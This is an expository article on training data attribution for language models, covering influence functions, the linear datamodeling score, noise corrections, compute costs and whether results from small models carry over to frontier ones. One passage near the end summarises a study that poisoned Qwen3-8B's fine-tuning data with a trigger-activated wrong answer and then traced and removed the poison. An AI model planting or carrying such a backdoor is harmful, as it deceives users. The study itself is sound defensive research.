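# Whether training data attribution validated on small language models stays accurate at frontier scale

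## How attribution is tested by retraining, and why only small models are tested

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example changed a given output or behaviour of a machine learning model. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how much a fitted result would change if a few data points were different. Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017, and much of the recent work concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from billions or trillions of tokens of text. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled study of one of the field's main methods, lists debugging, curating training data, and crediting or paying that data's rights holders among the uses of attribution.

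The most direct way to check an attribution estimate is to retrain the model on different data and see what changes. Training is expensive, so researchers run this check on small models, mostly ones with tens of millions to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The largest current models take millions of times more computation to train. Anyone who applies attribution to them relies on accuracy figures from far smaller models, and it is an open question how well those figures hold at the larger scale.

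### What an attribution score predicts

Suppose a model has trained on six documents, and someone wants to know where it learned the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". That sentence is the query. Document A is an encyclopedia entry on Canberra, B is a history of the federal parliament's move there from Melbourne, C is a quiz page that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital, D is a bread recipe, E is a page on Australian rivers, and F is a football report. An attribution method gives each document a score. If A scores 0.5, the method predicts that the same model, trained without A, would assign the query a lower probability. If C scores −1, it predicts that leaving out C would raise that probability.

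A document can closely resemble the query and still have had little influence on the model. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) planted copies of mathematics problems in the training data of a model with half a billion parameters, then tried to find the copies. A tool that compares texts found 89.8% of the copies for problems that the model had memorized and 94.2% for problems that it had not. The tool found matching text whether or not that text had affected the model.

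The best-known way to estimate influence without retraining is the influence function. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, give a general form for any model output. With the model's loss on the query as that output, the score of a training document d for a query q is:

**score(q, d) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)**

The loss L of a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, so a higher probability means a lower loss.

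- ∇L(d) is the training gradient. It has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss on d would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so this factor represents the push that d gives to the model.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Where the loss curves steeply, the rest of the corpus holds a parameter firmly in place and the inverse Hessian shrinks the push. Where the loss is nearly flat, the same push moves the parameter a long way.
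- ∇L(q) is the query gradient, which converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on the query.

A model with two parameters shows why the inverse Hessian matters. Let the query gradient be (1, 1), and let the curvature be 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. Document A has the gradient (2, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (−4, 0). The dot product of the query gradient and each training gradient gives A a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of −4. Including the inverse Hessian changes the scores to 2/4 = 0.5 for A, 1/0.5 = 2 for B and −4/4 = −1 for C. B now ranks above A because its gradient lies along a parameter that the other documents hardly constrain.

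The score is the rate at which the loss on the query falls as a document's weight in the average loss increases. Removing one document from a corpus of n lowers that weight by 1/n, so the formula predicts that the loss on the query will rise by the score divided by n. In a corpus of millions of documents, that change is usually tiny.

The Hessian in this formula has about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ entries for a model with 1.38 billion parameters, so every practical method approximates it. The derivation also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss and that the loss is bowl-shaped around that minimum, and neural networks meet neither condition exactly. Park and colleagues found that the influence function estimators they tried did much worse on neural networks than on simple models such as linear ones. Researchers therefore have to measure a method's accuracy, because they can't infer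 it from the algebra.

### Checking the prediction by retraining

The leave-one-out effect of a document is the change in the model's output when the model is retrained without that document. Dagli and colleagues write it as the loss on the query after training on the full corpus, minus the loss after training on everything except the document. A helpful document therefore gets a negative number, the reverse of the sign in the formula above. Influence functions approximate this effect, so the obvious way to test them is to compare their estimates with the effect measured by retraining.

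Testing attribution by retraining is slow because each document under test needs its own training run. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an example on GPT2-small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The test used 50 training examples, chosen at random before any method had produced a score, so that it would not cover only documents that some method ranked highly. For each of 50 random seeds, one model was trained on all the data and 50 models were each trained with a different one of those examples left out. Training is partly random, and without this repetition the randomness could easily hide the effect of a single example. Measuring the leave-one-out effects of 50 examples therefore took 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs, though each retrained model can be reused for any number of queries, in this case 487.

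Park and colleagues proposed the test that has since become standard, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Rather than removing single documents, it removes large random portions of the corpus, which moves the model's output much further. The procedure for one query runs as follows:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training corpus, each containing the same fraction of it, often half.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output on the query.
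3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the documents in it. That sum is the method's prediction for the subset.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and again by actual output, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

A method's LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries. The score is 1 if the method ranks the subsets perfectly and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the real one.

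The six documents above can serve as a small corpus. A, B and C keep their scores of 0.5, 2 and −1, and D, E and F get scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The example uses five subsets of three documents each. The log-probabilities in the table are invented.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability of the query after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, F | −0.9 | 1 | −3.1 | 2 |
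| A, C, F | −0.4 | 2 | −3.4 | 1 |
| D, E, F | 0.3 | 3 | −2.0 | 4 |
| B, C, E | 1.2 | 4 | −2.6 | 3 |
| A, B, D | 2.5 | 5 | −1.2 | 5 |

The differences between predicted and actual rank are −1, 1, −1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 4. For m subsets the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The method swapped two pairs of neighbouring subsets and otherwise ranked them correctly.

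Because the prediction is a sum, one bad score can distort it badly. If the method had given the football report a score of 50 and left the other five scores alone, the three subsets that contain F would have moved to the top of the predicted ranking, and the LDS would have fallen from 0.8 to −0.2. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the LDS requires a method to give calibrated scores to every example in the corpus, whereas a test that removes only the top-ranked examples is less sensitive to errors in the other scores.

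Summing the scores also assumes that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the effects of removing its members one by one. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for data attribution, states this assumption explicitly. It fails when documents are redundant. If the corpus held a second copy of A, removing either copy alone would change little, since the other would still teach the same fact, but removing both could change a lot. An LDS below 1 can therefore result from poor scores or from effects that do not add up, and the LDS alone does not distinguish the two.

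LDS values on real language models are well below the 0.8 of the toy example. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports 0.46 for EK-FAC, an influence function that uses a particular approximation of the Hessian, on GPT-2 small briefly fine-tuned on 4,656 chunks of Wikipedia text. Dagli and colleagues trained models from scratch on billions of tokens, and the best method they compared reached 0.17 at 1.38 billion parameters, against 0.09 for plain keyword matching. The two settings differ too much to compare the results directly, and part of the shortfall in any such figure comes from noise in the retrained models.

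### What the test costs

Five subsets would be far too few in practice. Park and colleagues put the requirement at 100 to 500 trained models. Vary and colleagues, who needed a very precise reference, trained GPT-2 small on 400 subsets with 20 random seeds each, or 8,000 runs. They wanted to reduce the computation the test needs, and their statistical corrections reproduce a standard five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings. But each retraining still takes as much computation as before, which they write "limits evaluation to small scales".

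*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates the compute for one training run at about 6 × parameters × training tokens, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). For each token, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms but is still the usual convention, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) uses the same two-plus-four count.

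Dagli and colleagues built their LDS on 256 subsets for each of four model sizes, with about 30% of the data in each subset. Applying the rule to their figures gives the following:

| Parameters | Training tokens | One run on the full data | 256 runs on 30% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 million | 2.7 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 537 million | 5.8 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
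| 897 million | 10.9 billion | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²² |

The model grows about fivefold from the top row to the bottom, and the compute grows more than thirtyfold because larger models also train on more text. Dagli and colleagues list a single Nvidia H100 processor as their hardware. At that chip's peak rate of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, the last entry in the table would take more than four months, which is a reason for some caution about how they obtained their ground truth. Smaller studies also need substantial compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, reports about 5,700 GPU-hours for validation by retraining.

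The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. That is about 3.3 million times the compute of the 1.38-billion-parameter model. A newer but less certain figure is a New York Times estimate of "nearly an octillion" (10²⁷) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, relayed in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). If the newspaper counted operations in the same way, that would be more than six million times the compute of the smaller model.

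Computing an LDS for Grok 4 with only 100 subsets, each holding half the training data, would take as much compute as 50 complete training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. On that trend, one ordinary training run would use that much compute about two and a half years after Grok 4's, but the developer would then have a much larger model to explain.

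This arithmetic rules out the test at frontier scale, but published tests stop near a billion parameters largely because their budgets are small. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) used a reference model of 760 million parameters because it was the largest that the team's academic compute allowed. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, treats scaling leave-one-out tests further as infeasible and turns to practical tasks such as data selection. A company with a frontier budget could test larger models. One per cent of Grok 4's compute would be enough for 100 half-data runs of a model with roughly 35 billion parameters, if training tokens grow in proportion to parameters as they did between Dagli and colleagues' larger models. Training such a model would still take several thousand times less compute than training a frontier model, but testing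 it would remove a good part of the extrapolation.

For models that nobody can retrain many times, researchers use substitutes that need less compute. The tail-patch test takes one extra training step on the retrieved documents and checks whether the query becomes more probable. *Bergson* includes a synthetic set of facts for checking whether a method retrieves the documents that logically entail a statement. These substitutes do not always agree. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews some benchmarks on which BM25, a standard keyword search formula, beats gradient-based attribution, and others on which it loses. *Under the Influence* raises a more basic objection, that evaluations on pretraining data do not verify whether the high-scoring documents have the property that produced the behaviour. Its own design trains one model on the full corpus and another on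 a corpus without the relevant documents. If only the first model acquires the behaviour, the removed documents must be the source, and a good method should find them. The design shows which group of documents mattered, but it gives no ranking within the group to compare with the scores.

### Two claims behind the word "transfer"

The claim that attribution results transfer from small models to large ones can mean two things. Accuracy transfer means a method that scores well on a small model scores as well when run on a large one. Influence transfer means influences computed on a small model also describe a large one, which depends on how models of different sizes learn from the same data.

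An attribution method can stay accurate on a large model even when a small model's scores don't carry over to it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that a small model names Canberra as the capital only because of document A, which states it directly, while a large model's answer also depends on document B, a history of the parliament from which the fact can be inferred. The small model's scores would then be misleading about the large one. An influence function might still be equally accurate on both, because each calculation uses the gradients of the model in question. In the opposite case, both models learn the fact from A, but the Hessian approximation that worked well for the small model is too crude for the large one, so the influence function run on the large model ranks an irrelevant bread recipe first. The small model's scores would then be the better guide to the large model.

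If an attribution method stays accurate on large models but the influence of training examples changes with scale, an auditor should compute gradients on the large model itself, despite the extra compute. If only the influence carries over, the auditor should compute scores on a small proxy model and apply them to the large one. A good linear datamodeling score (LDS) on a small model doesn't by itself support either approach, because it compares the small model's attribution scores only with that model's own retrained outputs.

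Published evidence on accuracy transfer and influence transfer comes from different kinds of experiment. Dagli and colleagues' results bear on accuracy transfer, because they scored most of the methods in their comparison at all four of their model sizes, against retrained models of the same size. (They give no score at the largest size for AirRep, a method based on learned text representations, because running it there was not feasible.) LoGRA, an influence function method that works with compressed gradients, had a low LDS of 0.11 at both the smallest and largest sizes, a thirtyfold range of compute. The score at the largest size is doubtful, because Dagli and colleagues also write that LoGRA was not feasible to run to completion there. Khaddaj and colleagues tested influence transfer by training small and large language models on the same ten datasets and comparing how the losses of each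 changed from one dataset to the next.

The second kind of experiment needs much less compute for large models. It used ten training distributions, whereas an LDS takes a hundred or more subsets, and a frontier developer that has already trained several large models on different data mixtures may have some of the necessary runs. Testing whether accuracy transfers has no such shortcut, because a method's scores on a large model must be checked against a set of retrained large models.

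## How noise distorts accuracy scores

An LDS compares predicted outputs with the outputs of retrained models, and both contain randomness. Two training runs on identical data produce different models because each starts from different random weights and reads the data in a different order. The predictions vary too, because they are based on attribution scores from one particular trained model. A low LDS can therefore result from a poor method or a noisy test. Vary and colleagues trace the distortion to retraining noise, noise in the attribution method, and too few subsets.

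### Retraining noise

For a given query and a subset S of the training data, F(S) is the query's average output over a very large number of models trained on S, each with a new random seed (the number that fixes the initialization and the data order). A single run gives F(S) plus an error that averages to zero. The LDS is supposed to measure how well the method's predictions correlate with F(S) across subsets, but a real study uses the mean output of only R models per subset, and Park and colleagues used five.

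The effect on the correlation follows in three steps:

1. Let σ_F² be the variance of F(S) across subsets, which is the part of the variation that the data cause, and let σ_ε² be the variance of the error in one run. The mean of R runs then has variance σ_F² + σ_ε²/R.
2. The covariance between the predictions and the mean output stays the same, because the error is unrelated to the predictions.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The noise has raised one of them by a factor of √(1 + σ_ε²/(R σ_F²)), so the correlation falls by the same factor.

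Writing λ for the ratio σ_ε²/σ_F² gives

**measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)**

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. Using more subsets does not remove it, because the formula depends only on λ and R.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ on three tasks, with 300 or 400 subsets per task and 20 or 40 seeds per subset. They trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on QNLI to judge whether a sentence answers a question. The third task was GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the median λ over queries and the score that a method with a true correlation of 0.40 would get.

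| Task | Median λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (BERT) | 0.19 | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.398 |
| WikiText-2 (GPT-2 small) | 0.39 | 0.339 | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| CIFAR-10 (image classifier) | 3.43 | 0.190 | 0.308 | 0.370 |

With one seed, the method scores 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.19 on CIFAR-10, though it is equally good on both. A method that predicted every F(S) perfectly would score only 0.475 on CIFAR-10 with one seed.

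Both language tasks start from a fixed pretrained model, so their seeds change only things like the data order and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The classifier started from random weights and has by far the largest λ. The tasks differ in too many other ways to show that the starting point is the cause. But pretraining a language model also starts from random weights, so 0.39 may be a poor guide to λ there.

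The formula holds for Pearson correlation, but the LDS correlates ranks. Vary and colleagues convert one into the other by assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. The two correlations differed by at most about 0.02 in the 220 settings they checked, so the conversion is a minor concern.

### Noise in the attribution scores and too few subsets

Attribution scores also change when the model is retrained on the same data. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK (Park et al.) and TracIn (which adds up gradient similarities over saved checkpoints) all give inconsistent scores when only the data order changes, and it proposes a new definition of influence for this reason. Some methods also add their own randomness. TRAK compresses gradients with random matrices, and EK-FAC samples labels from the model's predictions when it estimates the curvature.

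The usual remedy is to average scores from several trained models. The arithmetic is the same as for seeds. An ensemble of E models reaches about 1/√(1 + c/E) of the correlation of an unlimited ensemble, where c is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in the method's own predictions. Using this rule, Vary and colleagues forecast the LDS of larger ensembles from two members, to within 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and 0.005 on WikiText-2. However, the single-model version of TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five members for a reliable forecast.

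A frontier developer usually has only one finished model of a given kind, but EK-FAC's LDS of 0.46 on GPT-2 small came from scores averaged over ten models. If c were 1, the same method run on a single model would score about 0.34. An accuracy figure from an ensemble of small models therefore overstates the accuracy an auditor would get from one large model, even if nothing else about the method changed with size.

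Using too few subsets also biases the score. For a true rank correlation ρ and M subsets, the sample value averages

((M − 2)ρ + 3τ)/(M + 1)

where τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets that the method orders correctly minus the share that it orders wrongly. For ordinary bell-shaped data with ρ = 0.40, τ is about 0.27. Five subsets would then give 0.34 on average, and a hundred would give 0.396. A single query also has a random error of roughly 0.1 even with a hundred subsets. Averaging over many queries shrinks the random error but leaves the bias where it was.

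### Correcting the score

Correcting for retraining noise requires at least two seeds per subset (R ≥ 2), because σ_ε² is estimated from the variation between seeds. Subtracting σ_ε²/R from the variance of the mean outputs gives an estimate of σ_F², which replaces the inflated variance in the correlation. On WikiText-2, for instance, where σ_ε²/σ_F² is 0.39, noise would lower a true correlation of 0.40 to 0.366 with two seeds, and multiplying by √(1 + 0.39/2) recovers 0.40.

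With a fixed number of training runs, plain averaging involves a tradeoff between more seeds, which reduce attenuation, and more subsets, which reduce random error. Vary and colleagues prove that the error of the best compromise shrinks with the cube root of the number of runs, while the error of the corrected score shrinks with the square root. Cutting the error to a tenth would take about a thousand times as many runs with plain averaging and about a hundred times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds left much less bias than averaging over twenty.

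Many published figures are five-seed scores, which are attenuated by noise. To compare with them, one can estimate the noise-free correlation and λ from two seeds, then reapply the five-seed attenuation. This step reduces the number of retrainings two- to fivefold, and the reduction on WikiText-2 was 2.3- to 3.3-fold. An unbiased version of the rank correlation also reduces the number of subsets needed. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets matched the accuracy of 96. Vary and colleagues tested this version on its own only with image classifiers, and for the CIFAR-10 comparison they averaged the outputs over 40 seeds, so 32 subsets still required 1,280 training runs.

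These savings are small compared with the gap between test models and frontier models. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the compute for one run grows with the square of the model's size, so a fivefold saving allows a model about 2.2 times larger.

Noise corrections can also produce large errors. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) studied correcting both variables in a correlation for noise, using two measures of how hard each CIFAR-100 image is to learn. They averaged each measure over two seeds and applied Spearman's formula within each of the 100 classes. In 70 classes the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude, and the largest was about 24,000. The formula divides by an estimate of reliability, the share of the measured differences that would reappear with new seeds, and a noisy estimate can be near zero or negative. They prove that the expected squared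 error is infinite even when the reliability estimates use separate seeds. Their alternative corrects only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then divides by cautious upper estimates of them.

In the notation above, the reliability of the retrained outputs is 1/(1 + λ/R). It is 0.84 for GPT-2 with two seeds and 0.37 for CIFAR-10. If λ were 50, it would be 0.04, and with 300 subsets the random error of the estimate would be about 0.11, so the estimate would often be negative. To guard against this, Vary and colleagues' algorithm corrects only the retrained outputs and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. In their experiments, they also keep the estimated signal variance from falling below a quarter of the observed variance. The correction can then at most double a score, but when λ/R exceeds 3 the corrected score can stay too low. With two seeds per subset, λ/R reaches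 3 at λ = 6, which is less than twice the CIFAR-10 value.

### Comparing scores at two model sizes

Suppose a method has a true correlation of 0.40 at two model sizes, and λ is 0.39 at the smaller size and 3.43 at the larger. With five seeds, its score falls by a fifth, from 0.385 to 0.308, even though its true accuracy is the same. With one seed, it falls from 0.34 to 0.19. Noise can also hide a real improvement. If the true correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.50 with the same increase in λ, the five-seed score would be 0.385 at both sizes.

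λ has some reason to change, since in a larger corpus each document counts for less while the randomness of training need not shrink. But Vary and colleagues report it for one model on each task, and nothing in their results gives its trend with size. The flat 0.11 that Dagli and colleagues found for LoGRA across a thirtyfold range of compute is therefore hard to interpret without λ at each size, quite apart from the doubt over the run at the largest size.

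A study with 256 subsets could measure λ by retraining 30 of them with a second seed, which would use about 12% more compute. If the noise is roughly normal, 30 pairs estimate σ_ε² for one query to within about 25%, and averaging over queries should reduce the error. That is precise enough to distinguish a λ of 0.4 from a λ of 3.

### Which counterfactual a method should be scored against

The attenuation formula treats the average over seeds as the true value and any deviation from it as error. Researchers disagree about whether that average is what an attribution method should predict.

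Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that a document's effect on the mean prediction is only part of its influence. Since training on a dataset can produce many different models, they treat each run as a draw from a distribution and define a document's influence as the change in that distribution when the document is left out. The change can be a shift in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The standard linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests only the shift in the mean. In a toy regression problem, removing one data point shifted the mean prediction most, while removing another barely shifted it but made the retrained models' predictions much more spread out. They propose a distributional LDS that could test for such effects,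 but their experiments use small regression problems and handwritten digits, not language models.

Their view also explains some of the poor results of influence functions on the leave-one-out test, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the methods fail. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the test "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of models so little that detecting the change takes a great many runs.

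Someone investigating a deployed model may not care about the average model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the expected squared error of a prediction into the distance between the prediction and the average output, which a better method can reduce, and the variance between runs, which no method can reduce because the data do not cause it. The paper eliminates this variance by fixing the initialization and the data order, then predicts how that specific model would have turned out with different data. Its method works backwards through the recorded training run to compute the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight. In tests that removed a random 1% of the data, the method reached an LDS of 0.96 on an image classifier and 0.97 on a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters. The best earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier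 and did no better than chance on Gemma in the same tests.

Part of that gap may come from the prediction target. EK-FAC and TRAK work from finished models and ignore the order in which a run read its data, so they can at best predict the average across runs. When they are tested on one fixed run, everything specific to that run lowers their scores. The tests also differ in other ways, since Vary and colleagues removed half the data. An LDS of 0.97 for one method and 0.46 for another is therefore weak evidence of their relative quality unless both come from the same test. Each MAGIC query also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, which rules the method out for a frontier pretraining run.

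Scores that are accurate for one run may not hold for another. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained models of 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic, and applied MAGIC to short stretches of training. On the larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four 100-step windows. But when they scored the same blocks of text under a different seed, batch size or optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.09 or less. The types of data that ranked highest and lowest were more stable. Worked examples and bare arithmetic facts were overrepresented more than twofold among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and this pattern recurred across runs.

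Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect single-run predictions over many seeds gives a perfect prediction of the average. That could take many seeds, because Lee and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.09 between runs. At 0.09, the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements gives a reliability of 0.50 after ten runs. If rankings of individual documents depend this much on the seed, so would payments under the proposal to pay rights holders by attribution, unless the developer averaged over several training runs or paid for types of data. The evidence covers short windows in small models, though, and a document's score over a whole pretraining run could be more stable. Lee and colleagues could not settle this because the calculation overflowed over the full 30,518 steps of the smaller model, and a stabilized version scored an LDS of only about 0.2, based on 12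 subsets per seed, too few to distinguish it from zero.

A narrower test drops one example from one update step of a recorded run and leaves everything else unchanged. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored methods against this test. They found that a formula matched to AdamW, the optimizer used for most language models, did much better than the usual formula, which assumes plain gradient descent. With continued training of GPT-2 on WikiText-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84. On Llama 3.2-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.67 depending on the learning rate (the size of each update), and was highest at the smallest learning rate. The drop from GPT-2 to Llama does not show an effect of size, because the data and the learning rates changed too.

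Methods that estimate different kinds of influence would disagree even if every method were exact. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence by three choices: the behaviour to explain, the change made to a training example, and the training process that follows the change. In a simple image classifier where they could compute the answers accurately, removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of the training data. The effect of one update step was almost unrelated to the effect of re-optimizing the model completely. Influence functions on neural networks estimate another kind of influence, the proximal Bregman response, which describes how the finished model shifts when it has to stay near its current predictions and weights.

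The LDS adds up individual scores, so a method that captures interactions between documents can predict retraining well and still get a poor LDS. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) tested a nonlinear predictor on a task with eight groups of training data. The predictor's forecasts for whole subsets correlated with the retrained outputs at 0.738, while sums of its scores for single groups correlated at 0.386.

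Changing the behaviour to be explained requires no extra retraining of the model under study, so it is easier to vary on larger models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, on science questions that included poisoned examples. These taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. The researchers then searched for the poisoned examples with TracIn and measured its accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect search scores 1 and a random one scored 0.105. TracIn scored 0.48 when they traced the loss on the whole response and 0.87 when they traced the model's raw score for the target answer. Removing the tenth of the data that the second version ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from about 81% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions.

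## Whether a change of training data affects small and large models alike

A small model's attribution scores can stand in for a frontier model's only if a change in the training data affects both models in similar ways. Researchers can test this without any attribution method by training models of both sizes on the same altered data.

### Models of different sizes trained on the same corpora

Khaddaj and colleagues ran this comparison on language models. Their reference model has 760 million parameters, and their proxies go down to about 40 million. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a smaller proxy takes less compute both because it has fewer parameters and because it trains on fewer tokens. The smallest proxy has about 1/19 of the reference model's parameters and took about 1/370 of the compute to train.

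The researchers used ten training corpora. Six were natural collections: a general web mix, arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia, Semantic Scholar articles and Markdown files. Algorithms selected the other four from C4, a large web crawl, and one of these held the pages that an algorithm had rated most harmful. The researchers measured every model's loss on two sets of general text (C4 and the Pile) and four benchmarks (HellaSwag, LAMBADA, SQuAD and TriviaQA). On each test set, the ten corpora give ten pairs of losses, one from the small model and one from the large. The coefficient of determination, R², measures how well a straight line through these pairs predicts the large model's losses, and it equals 1 when the prediction is exact.

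A 57-million-parameter proxy used 175 times less compute than the reference model, and its losses generally tracked the reference model's closely. The smallest proxy's losses also tracked closely on four test sets, but less so on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Agreement improved as the proxies got larger. The figure of 175 is uncertain because the paper's appendix describes the small model in the same comparison as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute.

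Small proxies did no better than random guessing on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, yet their losses still correlated highly with the reference model's. A likely reason is that the loss falls with every small rise in the right answer's probability, while accuracy improves only when that answer becomes more probable than the wrong ones. Poor performance alone therefore does not explain the failures on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

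The evidence is weaker for single queries, the usual subject of attribution. Khaddaj and colleagues also correlated the losses on individual test questions. The small and large models' losses agreed on the great majority of HellaSwag questions but much less consistently on SQuAD questions.

The ten corpora are also so different that small and large models can easily agree on them. A model that has read only Markdown files will predict ordinary prose badly at any size. Suppose the large model's loss equals the small model's loss plus a constant and a random discrepancy with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the corpora are so different that the small model's losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, R² is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0025), or 0.99. If the corpora are close variants and the losses have a standard deviation of 0.02, the same discrepancy gives an R² of 0.14. Removing a few documents from a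 corpus produces small differences like those between close variants, so a high R² across ten very different corpora is weak evidence that the models agree about the effect of single documents.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested corpora that are often more alike. Many are variants of one another, with code removed, a stricter quality filter or a different blend of the same two sources. The study trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds, though most of the repeat runs below the largest size stopped early. It measured how often ranking with small models identifies the better of two corpora, defined as the one that gives the one-billion-parameter models higher average benchmark accuracy. Models of about 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. About 60 of the 300 pairs were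 therefore in the wrong order, even though the one-billion-parameter models used only about 44 times as much compute.

Some of those errors are probably noise, since the standard deviation of benchmark accuracy between seeds could reach two percentage points at the largest size. Very small models were enough to rank corpora on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning, was hard to predict at every size. Fitting a curve to several small sizes and extrapolating it did no better than ranking the corpora at one size, in any of the eight versions tested.

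None of these experiments comes near frontier scale. Grok 4 took about 7 million times the compute of Khaddaj and colleagues' reference model, which is roughly three successive jumps of 175 times. If the correlation across each jump were 0.95 and the discrepancies were unrelated, the correlation across all three would be about 0.86. If it were 0.8 across each jump, the overall correlation would be about 0.5. Nobody has measured the later jumps. An auditor could instead keep the gap at 175 times by using a much larger proxy, which would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train once. Retraining it a hundred times on half the data would take 29% of Grok 4's compute.

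### How the learning rate changes the ranking

The ranking of two corpora can reverse when the learning rate changes, even if the model stays the same size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained GPT-2 small on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version with stricter removal of repetitive text. At the lower of two ordinary learning rates, DCLM gave lower loss and better benchmark results. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better.

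They explain the flip with a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training corpus, g_v the gradient on the validation text, H the Hessian of the validation loss and η the learning rate. Then

**change in validation loss ≈ −η · (g_v · g) + (η²/2) · gᵀHg**

The first term is the gain from moving in a useful direction, and the second is the penalty for overshooting where the loss curves. Suppose that corpus P has an alignment g_v · g of 2 and a curvature term gᵀHg of 20, while corpus Q has 1.5 and 4. P lowers the loss more at a learning rate of 0.01 (by 0.019, against 0.0148 for Q), but Q lowers it more at 0.1 (by 0.13, against 0.10 for P).

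Developers tune the learning rate and other settings to the corpus they finally choose. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that a small run should predict how well the large model does on each corpus after tuning. They say the usual practice of using one configuration for all corpora, as in DataDecide, can mislead. Khaddaj and colleagues list one learning rate for their models of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters, so their comparison may have the same problem.

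Their remedy is to train the proxy at a very low learning rate, about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ instead of the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴ for GPT-2 small. The second term in the formula shrinks with the square of η, so the useful direction dominates. They tested this on 23 data recipes:

- ten mixtures of the Pile's domains
- three existing web corpora
- six strengths of a quality filter
- four levels of deduplication

Tuning the target models separately for each recipe brought the full project to more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, the proxies' recipe rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with those of the tuned GPT-2 Large. At learning rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three proxy models. In the worst cases, the recipe picked with a standard proxy gave the target model a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe did.

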